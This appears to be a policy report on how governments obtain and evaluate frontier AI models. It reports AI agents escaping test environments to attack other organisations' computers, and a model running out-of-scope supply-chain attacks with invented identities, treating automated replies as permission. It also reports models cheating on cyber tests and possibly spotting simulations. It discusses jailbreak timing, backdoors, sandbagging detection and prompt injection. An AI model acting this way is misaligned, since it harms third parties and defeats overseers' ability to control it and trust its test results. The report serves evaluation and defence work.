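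Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. The request, from the Office of the National Cyber Director, covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Mint relayed that the White House wanted to review the models and secure American systems before partners saw them.

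If the official described the policy correctly, it determined who tests first and did not permanently exclude the British. That would fit with Astra, which the British may have received after the Americans had finished testing it. It is less clear that the policy explains Mythos 5.1. Mint treated Anthropic's decision as compliance with the request, but the company had said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations, and it may have chosen that restriction itself.

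In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This may have marked the end of the dispute, but Google was not one of the two companies that the White House had reportedly asked to wait, and Narayan did not name the other models. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. The public still can't tell whether British testers ever saw Mythos 5.1, or whether they received Opus 5.5 before its launch.

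The episode shows that British testing requires the developer to agree and the developer's home government not to object. Nobody had paid much attention to the second condition until Washington objected, apparently just by making a request. UK AISI's skill and good relations with the companies were not enough to prevent this. Narayan himself said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

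Going second also leaves less time for testing. If American testers take 30 days and the company launches on day 35, British testers have five days, which is enough for automated question sets but not for a study with human volunteers.

Parliament could solve part of the problem by forbidding companies to sell a frontier model in Britain before UK AISI had tested it. An American company would then have to delay its British launch or persuade Washington to let it share the model sooner. Britain is a smaller market than the United States or the EU, so many companies would probably accept the delay. Britons would get the model late, while foreign attackers could use it against British networks from the day it launched elsewhere. An understanding between the two governments that gave the second tester a fixed number of days might be more useful than a law. UK AISI and CAISI have already assessed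 a model, Kimi K3, together.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU has the legal power that Britain lacks. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's answers to earlier questions do not show whether it has complied with the Act. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Before asking for access, it may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

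A formal request for access must give the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with this or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. If there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law, it may order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market.

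These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, is probably closer to the documents. The requests' legal force is also somewhat uncertain, because Mondaq calls them legally binding while Mätzler gives their title as "Simple request for information". One set covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. Another, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

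By autumn the Commission was more concerned about several developers' AI agents, which had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations' computers, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, which the press reported in October as an investigation.

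On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said opening investigations was still possible. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

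The Commission does not seem to have used Article 92 to evaluate a model yet. In November three civil society groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to follow up the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded" evaluations, presumably ones carried out from inside the developer.

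There is also a dispute about when the law begins to apply. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers have contested the Act's reach in this case, and that some hold that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico answered that the EU would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model got out of its test environment and affected the European market. This may be enough for the Hugging Face case. For evaluators, though, it is a large concession, because British and American testers do much of their most useful work on models still in testing. The Commission has a right to far deeper access than CAISI or UK AISI can insist on, but it may have to wait until the model is on the market. Its power to keep a model off the market suggests that it sees some role for itself before then,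 and a court may have to decide how large.

### Two American bills

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers above a threshold of computing power to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The two main proposals of 2026 differ on who should do the testing.

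The American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill on 10 November. Developers would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The Commerce Department would write the rules. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber-attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. According to MeriTalk, release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but a developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

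The deadline prevents the government from blocking a model by doing nothing, but it also limits how thorough a review can be when the agency is short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations with a similar deadline would bind developers only in proportion to the evaluator's capacity. If the NSA had three teams that each needed 45 days per model, and developers submitted six models in the same week, three of the models would pass the 60-day limit with their reviews unfinished. Submissions could plausibly cluster like this, since OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models on a single day in September. A developer might also gain by answering the NSA's questions slowly, unless the rules stopped the clock while the agency waited.

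The term "substantial modification" could also cause problems, because developers change their models all the time. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that whether a rule can be enforced depends on how such terms are defined. It notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report.

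The FRONTIER Act relies on private assessors under government licence. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a single national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules. In the text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer's duties grow with its size:

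| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of compliance with its own published safety framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus a report at least every six months from a licensed verification organisation on whether its precautions are adequate |

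A very large developer would have to give its verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary, and the assessment would cover the developer's internal use of models as well as their release. The developer could impose security rules on the verifier, but the verifier would have to report any material limit on its access. CAISI and UK AISI could adopt this reporting rule immediately, and it would take little effort. Readers who know that the testers never saw the reduced-safeguard model can judge how much weight to give a reassuring result.

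The fine for a violation is up to $1 million a day. The smallest company in the top tier would earn about $4.6 million a day, so it would lose more than a fifth of its revenue by refusing to comply. A company ten times as large would lose about 2%, and it might accept that loss to gain a month's lead over its rivals. It is therefore important that the attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance.

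In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model. The secretary would first have to find that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, roughly a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee vote in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By the end of November Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,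 2026). Her version would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, and would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Both this bill and Gottheimer's will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes them first. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Trahan's new draft probably matters more than the July text.

### Consent or compulsion

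Voluntary testing is quicker to set up and change than compulsory testing. CAISI drafted its agreements to be flexible, and a developer that trusts the evaluators can send them a model as soon as it is ready. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and very large developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire one. The first compulsory assessment might come 18 months or more after the law passed, and the models would be several generations newer by then.

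Supporters of voluntary testing also argue that it makes developers more candid. A company has less to fear from showing evaluators an embarrassing result if they can't block its product, and may have its lawyers review every answer if they can. Developers do give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, which is consistent with this argument, but nobody knows what they would have shared if testing had been compulsory.

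Experience in Europe suggests that a legal duty to report incidents does not guarantee full information. According to Virkkunen, OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents to the AI Office as the Act requires, but the Commission learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A voluntary system would have the same problem.

The main argument for compulsory testing is that a voluntary scheme covers only the companies that agree to it, and a company with a rushed model and poor safeguards has the most reason to refuse. A voluntary scheme also puts careful developers at a disadvantage, because a developer that waits a month for a review loses that month to any rival that skips it. A rule for everyone would remove the rival's advantage, at least among companies that sell in the country. It would not reach a foreign developer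 that published its weights from abroad.

Gottheimer also argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is right about the clearances, but this is a reason to use government testers rather than to make access compulsory, and CAISI's government testers already get access by agreement.

A government could require every developer to submit its frontier models for evaluation and still let the company decide whether to release them, as in the proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined. Evaluators would get access to every frontier model without relying on developers' goodwill, and a mistaken finding would do limited damage because the government could not block a release because of it.

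If evaluators had a veto, they would need methods that could withstand an appeal and enough staff to avoid delaying harmless models. They would also have to base refusals mainly on dangerous things they had seen a model do, since a model's failure to do something dangerous in a test proves little. Even a demonstrated ability would not always justify a refusal, because good safeguards may keep most users from using it.

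On present evidence, the case for compulsory access is much stronger than the case for a routine veto. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act could handle the rare model that is clearly too dangerous to release. Voluntary agreements would still be worth keeping alongside the law, because a statute that makes developers hand over a model cannot easily make their engineers point out when evaluators have set it up badly.

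## What a shared evaluation would have to test

American policy has at least four different lists of the dangers evaluators should look for. The White House's Executive Order 14409 limits its classified benchmark to "advanced cyber capabilities". Gottheimer's American AI Security Act adds three kinds of weapon, MeriTalk reported. NIST gave the TRAINS Taskforce a longer list of fields, which ends with "and more". The June text of the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), under which developers could agree to classified or unclassified tests, also lists ways of attacking an AI system.

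| Source of the list | Status | Dangers listed |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, section 3 | In force; voluntary for developers | Cyber |
| American AI Security Act | Bill; compulsory for developers | Cyber; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Bill; voluntary for developers | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; attacks on AI systems |
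| TRAINS Taskforce | Running since November 2024 | Cyber; chemical and biological security; radiological and nuclear security; critical infrastructure; conventional military capabilities |

A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but was mediocre at hacking, would not become a covered frontier model under the order. None of the lists includes harm that a model does unasked, though the taskforce's "and more" could cover it. Developers already treat it as a separate danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names two routes to severe cyber harm, malicious users and unauthorised action by the model, and says that the company needs safeguards against both. An evaluation that covered only the dangers in the table would test for malicious use but not for unauthorised action.

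### Cyber-attacks

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI has 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each tests one skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such challenges were too simple and unrealistic to show what an advanced model could do to a real network, and that they left out the defenders. The institute therefore began to build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks on which a model can try a whole attack.

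One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a company's network. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from a first look around to full control of the network, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. The evaluators count how many steps a model completes before it uses up its budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

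AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint (version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, after an earlier count of 2. Ten runs are too few to rank models precisely, but the gap between the checkpoints suggests that two agencies sharing results could both test "Mythos Preview" and describe rather different models.

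The range showed that a model could take over a small, weakly defended network on its own once it was inside. It could not show much more, because the network had no active defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. Zero Energy separates its corporate, management and research systems, protects its internal traffic, and runs software that monitors individual machines for attacks. Its designers did not deliberately build in a route through it. The model gets a computer with hacking tools but no passwords, and has to recover the stored form of the research administrator's password.

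The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its hardest cybersecurity simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

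A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that the designers had meant to shield, so the test shows little about breaking in from outside. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. The evaluators had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, and one of Windows's main password protections was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. The institute also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. However, the NCSC noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The NCSC thinks the newest models may already be able to compromise some British companies without human help.

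Even a good range leaves out some dangerous abilities, such as finding new flaws in widely used software. OpenAI found that Astra could discover several flaws in a hardened operating system and combine them to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user's account. It could also break out of a web browser's sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. New flaws in such software threaten well-run networks as well as poorly run ones, so evaluators should test for this ability directly. They also have to read the transcripts, because UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that reaches the goal by exploiting a fault in the test has not shown that it can attack a company.

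A model's cyber score is not a forecast of the damage it will cause. A released model has safeguards, and a criminal still has to choose a target, get in and avoid the people defending it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe. But a few weeks without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the ability is harmless, and about a month after Epoch AI wrote, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

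### Biology

Biology has no real equivalent of a cyber range, so evaluators test parts of the work separately. Question sets are the cheapest method, but many are now too easy for the models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, a school-testing technique that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. It found that many benchmark tasks no longer provided useful information. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks, which in theory are most relevant to real risks.

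Uplift studies come closer to the question governments care about. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports one on biology tasks that people do at a computer. Novices with models did significantly better than novices with only the internet, and also did better than experts.

A randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, produced a much less alarming result. Of the people with a model, 5.2% completed the laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, or about four people out of 77 against five out of 76. A rough calculation puts the model's effect between a nine-point drop in the completion rate and a six-point rise. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it could have missed a near doubling of the success rate.

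The two studies are compatible, because a novice can learn from a model what to do next and still contaminate the sample. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in December 2025, is harder to reconcile with them. It said that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. The tasks may have been easier or the models newer. Agencies could settle this more easily by giving novices the same tasks, and they would need to repeat the trial with current models anyway.

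Specialised AI tools that work on proteins or other biological data, rather than ordinary text, add to the problem. Their makers may limit who can use them. In October 2026 UK AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited published information. If they can, limiting access achieves less. A biology evaluation should therefore let the model write and run software as well as answer questions.

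### Chemistry

DualChem is the first benchmark from CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and most are neither plainly innocent nor plainly malicious. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts chose the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale then tested roughly 30 frontier models on them. The models generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67% right.

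DualChem also records whether a model answers or refuses. The models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was, and even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, they answered in most cases. Scale had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This suggests that the models' judgement is poor. Not every answer should count as a failure, though, because most people who ask an ambiguous chemistry question are presumably students or chemists, and a model could get a perfect refusal score by refusing to help any of them.

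Scale wanted to learn how much uplift a novice gets, but a question set alone cannot measure this because no novice takes part. An answer that is wrong in one step might mislead a novice completely, while an expert would notice and correct it. The same model could therefore give more uplift to a trained chemist than to a beginner, though people usually fear that beginners would gain more.

An average score can also hide how a model does on the tasks that matter. OpenAI's MedChemBench, a set of 99 drug-design problems, is a harmless example. Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the marks overall, with 95.4% for reconstructing molecules but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting their measured properties. OpenAI could not rule out that its models had already seen the published sources, which would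 raise the scores. It also allowed only one attempt at each problem, without tools, which probably lowered them.

Evaluators often group chemistry with biology, as TRAINS does, but the two pose different dangers. In the discussion under *It's time we took chem out of chem bio*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the author points out that a pathogen can spread from person to person, whereas a chemical does harm roughly in proportion to the amount released. A biological test should therefore concentrate on whether somebody could make a dangerous agent even once, while a chemical test also has to cover producing and handling large quantities, which a set of questions about molecules may miss.

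### Nuclear weapons, infrastructure and military uses

Cleared scientists have to grade a model's answers about nuclear weapons, since a confident, detailed but wrong answer might alarm anyone else. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, involve fewer design secrets. Much of the radiological assessment could probably be unclassified, except for questions about how particular sites guard their material.

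An evaluation of AI and "critical infrastructure" can cover attacks by AI or attacks on AI. UK AISI's range "Cooling Tower" tests the first by simulating an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete it because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers it had to get past first, so the failure was little evidence of whether it could sabotage machinery. A later checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. Evaluators could learn more by also starting some runs at the control system itself.

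The US Energy Department and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory have a testbed, Mjölnir, that lets power companies upload a model and measure how easily an attacker could manipulate it or make it leak information, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. A grid operator choosing between two models needs this result more than a comparison of their hacking ability.

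Conventional military capability is the hardest entry to turn into a test. Armies want models that plan operations well, so a government would see a high score as a danger only if an enemy had the model. How great the danger is also depends on what weapons and software the enemy already has. Defence ministries can assess this for themselves, and it does not belong in an evaluation shared by ten governments.

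### Safeguards

UK AISI measures safeguards mainly by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's rules. By December 2025 it could bypass every system it had tested, but the time needed had risen between model generations from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. In 2026 its researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI responded with several updates, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

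A jailbreak that takes an expert six hours to develop is out of reach for a casual user, but only until someone publishes or sells the method. Evaluators therefore need to consider the time to first jailbreak together with how quickly the developer notices and fixes the gap. UK AISI has also developed an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems, so hours of human effort may soon be the wrong measure. The computing power an attack uses and the number of accounts blocked during it might stay useful for longer.

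Evaluators should also read each answer, because a model may agree to a dangerous request and then write something harmless or wrong. Its refusal is weak, but the attacker gets nothing useful. CAISSI's published DualChem evidence covers requests that need no jailbreak because their purpose is ambiguous. Together, the British and American findings suggest that evaluators need to test models against both determined attackers and people who just ask politely.

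For a model with public weights, a shared evaluation would have to test how long a safeguard survives when users can retrain the model. UK AISI tested removing dangerous material from the training data of open protein models. The filtering was effective and did little harm to other abilities, but it did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, a short round of further training. An evaluator who tested only the published copy would have greatly overestimated the protection.

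### What models do unasked

In September 2026 UK AISI reported the strongest published result so far on harm that an agent was not asked to do. It gave models a simulated security test with a limited scope and checked whether they attacked anything outside that scope. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

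Unclear instructions explain only part of this. Even after the evaluators rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally attacked simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when its written reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.

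The evaluators had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the figure does not apply to the public product. A harder problem is that Astra may have noticed that the environment was a simulation and changed its behavior. This could skew the result in either direction, since a model might behave better because it suspects a test, or take the rules less seriously because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

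OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in browsing and office work. Both findings could easily be right, because a model may be more careful with a customer's files and more reckless in a hacking task. A single score for "behaviour" would hide that difference. The British test is more useful for security agencies because it tested the model in a setting where its most dangerous skill was relevant.

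A good result in one setting is equally hard to generalise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no instances. Two of the models often refused to take part, so the test could not show how they would have done the work. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that none of the models the institute had tested had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour, but Astra showed such behaviour in a different test nine months later.

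UK AISI drew on earlier incidents in its supply-chain work and thinks this method can be scaled up. The method is sensible because an incident shows that a failure is possible, and evaluators can then test whether new models repeat it. But it cannot find failures that no earlier model has had, and the institute calls how to find them an urgent open question.

### Chinese models and hidden backdoors

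CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models in cyber capability, but that lag does not give defenders much time. AISI found that by the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were performing like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The NCSC expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

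This gives agencies another reason to measure the full ability of closed models, even those with good safeguards, because the results roughly indicate what anyone will be able to download several months later. Downloadable models can also be much cheaper to use. A full-length run on a British cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. An attacker could try the weaker DeepSeek model about 70 times for the same money.

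To judge whether a foreign model is safe to use inside a government, evaluators have to look for backdoors as well as test its capabilities. Finding a backdoor by trial and error is extremely difficult. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^20 possible sequences, and an evaluator who tried a million every second would need about three million years to try them all. Planting a backdoor may be much easier. UK AISI's 2025 work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that attackers could poison training data more easily than researchers had believed.

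Evaluators can instead look for suspicious patterns inside the weights, or test the triggers a spy would most likely choose, such as the name of a ministry. They could check their methods by planting a backdoor in a copy of the model and asking a second team to find it. UK AISI has used a similar exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by a model). If the second team misses the planted backdoor, its failure to find a Chinese one is very weak evidence that none exists. Finding the planted one would make that evidence somewhat stronger, but the evaluators still could not certify the model as clean.

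The House science committee's bill lists other attacks that are easier to test for. In a serialization attack, someone hides malicious code in the file that stores the model, so that opening the file infects the computer. Ordinary security tools can look for this before anyone runs the model. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read. Evaluators can measure how often the agent follows the hidden instructions, and they should test American and European models too.

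### Which tests agencies can share

Evaluators keep test material secret for several reasons, and only some of them require security clearances. They keep a chemistry question private so that models cannot train on it, and they withhold a working answer about a pathogen because it could help someone make the pathogen. Institutes can exchange both kinds of material under ordinary confidentiality agreements. They need clearances when the test or its grading depends on what a state knows about weapons, enemies or its own hacking methods.

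By this standard, most of the work can be shared. A private company helped build Zero Energy, and the result is as serious as any a government has published on AI and hacking. Scale developed DualChem with a civilian agency. Safeguard and behavioural tests don't require state secrets, although evaluators should share a working jailbreak only with the developer until it is fixed. Cyber ranges are the best place to start sharing, because building one took five months and each run costs a few hundred dollars.

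The NSA still has a distinct job, because its experts can tell whether a technique that a model invented is new to hostile intelligence services and whether it would work against military networks. They could test this by adding classified attacks and targets to a common range. This would be better than building a separate test, since CAISI and foreign institutes could use the unclassified part to check whether the NSA had set up the model competently. A common public version would have little value for nuclear weapon design, where the grading itself is secret.

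Agencies that share a test also share its faults. If ten institutes had copied Zero Energy on its first day, all would have inherited its misconfigured router, and their matching results would have seemed like stronger evidence than they were. Ten teams might have found the error sooner than one, though. It would be sensible for agencies to run the common version, with one or two changing the network's layout each time to see whether the result holds.

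### A minimum list

A shared evaluation should include at least the following tests. They describe what to find out rather than name particular benchmarks, because even a range that its builders expected to last beyond 2026 did not last that long.

1. An attack on a defended cyber range, once from outside the network and once from inside. Among the cyber tests here, only a range makes the model plan and carry out a whole attack, and the two starting points separate breaking in from spreading. UK AISI plans this change for Zero Energy.
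2. A search for unknown flaws in current, widely used software. Such flaws endanger organisations that have done everything right, and a range may not reveal whether a model can find them.
3. Held-out questions and computer-based tasks in biology and chemistry, with separate scores for each subject. They are cheap enough to run on every model. A high score should lead to closer study and not directly to a verdict.
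4. A laboratory trial with novices, perhaps once a year and with the strongest model available. It is too slow to run before each release, but without it evaluators are guessing how far knowledge turns into practical ability. The trial needs several hundred people, because 153 were too few to detect a moderate effect.
5. A short nuclear and radiological assessment, which cleared scientists grade. Few models will come close to being dangerous, but the harm would be extreme.
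6. A timed attack on the safeguards of the version that users will get, repeated after the developer's repairs. Most misuse will go through this version, and the GPT-5.5 case shows how easily the final repair goes unchecked.
7. Agent tests in which the model has a chance to do serious harm that nobody requested, some based on past incidents and some new. Careful users cannot prevent this harm by having good intentions, and jailbreak tests do not look for it.
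8. Prompt injection tests for any model that will act as an agent. A stranger who can send such an agent an email might otherwise gain all the access that its owner gave it.
9. For a model whose developer the government does not trust, a scan of the files and a search for backdoors, with planted ones as a check on the searchers. Agencies can skip this for models that they will never use themselves.

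## How to make results from different evaluators comparable

Two agencies can run the same test on the same model and report very different scores if they use different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and gives it tools. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps in view. If one government had used the first harness and another the second, they would have seemed to disagree about whether the test was still difficult for Astra.

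Both scores are valid, but the one from the standard harness is better for comparing models because the harness treats every company's model alike. The higher score is closer to what Astra can do with software that suits it, so it is more useful to an official who wants to know what a skilled attacker could achieve. NAAIMES advises evaluators always to score answers in the same way, but to let what they want to learn determine how far they standardise prompts and settings. If a standard prompt confuses one model, the result reveals little about that model's ability.

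Security agencies want to compare models and also to know the worst each could do, so they should run important tests in two ways. In a common run, every agency would use the same harness, prompts and computing budget. In a best-effort run, each would use the best methods it has. If two agencies' results from the common run differ by more than chance would explain, one of them has probably made a mistake. A difference in the best-effort run may only mean that one agency has better engineers, and the other can ask them about their methods.

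### The model and its settings

A product name is not enough to identify a model, as the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview showed. Different companies may also serve the same model with different context lengths or degrees of compression. Evaluators choose the reasoning effort, which controls how much work a model does before it answers, and the temperature, which controls how random its answers are. Answers vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. Two agencies using identical settings should therefore expect similar success rates, but not identical answers.

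The form of a question also matters. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warned in November 2026 that a safety score can change with the order of the answer options, or with a switch from multiple-choice to open questions. Conditions can also change within one institute. UK AISI tightened its agents' internet access after an incident in its cyber tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). This was sensible, but an agent that can look up a hacking technique may do better than one that can't. Anyone who compares the institute's summer and autumn scores needs to know which agents had access.

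Elicitation is harder to standardise because the evaluator is searching for the prompts and settings that work best. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same questions and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. NAAIMES therefore recommends dividing the questions into three groups: two to five questions for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. The evaluator should not look at the last group until the tuning is over.

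Reserving tasks for a final score makes the results of a small test much less precise. UK AISI's narrow cyber suite has 95 tasks, so a final group of 25% would contain about 24. If a model solved half of them, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time) would run from 31% to 69%. With all 95 tasks, it would run from 40% to 60%. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. Agencies that share a test should also agree to divide the tasks the same way. Otherwise, one agency may share a prompt that it tuned on tasks another is saving for its final score.

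### Computing budgets

An agent usually scores higher when evaluators let it use more tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* describes tests of this on seven benchmarks. Success rates on software engineering tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million tokens to ten million. Models needed more than ten million tokens to solve about 8% of the cyber tasks, and some of those took 50 million. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, raising the budget above the standard one made no difference.

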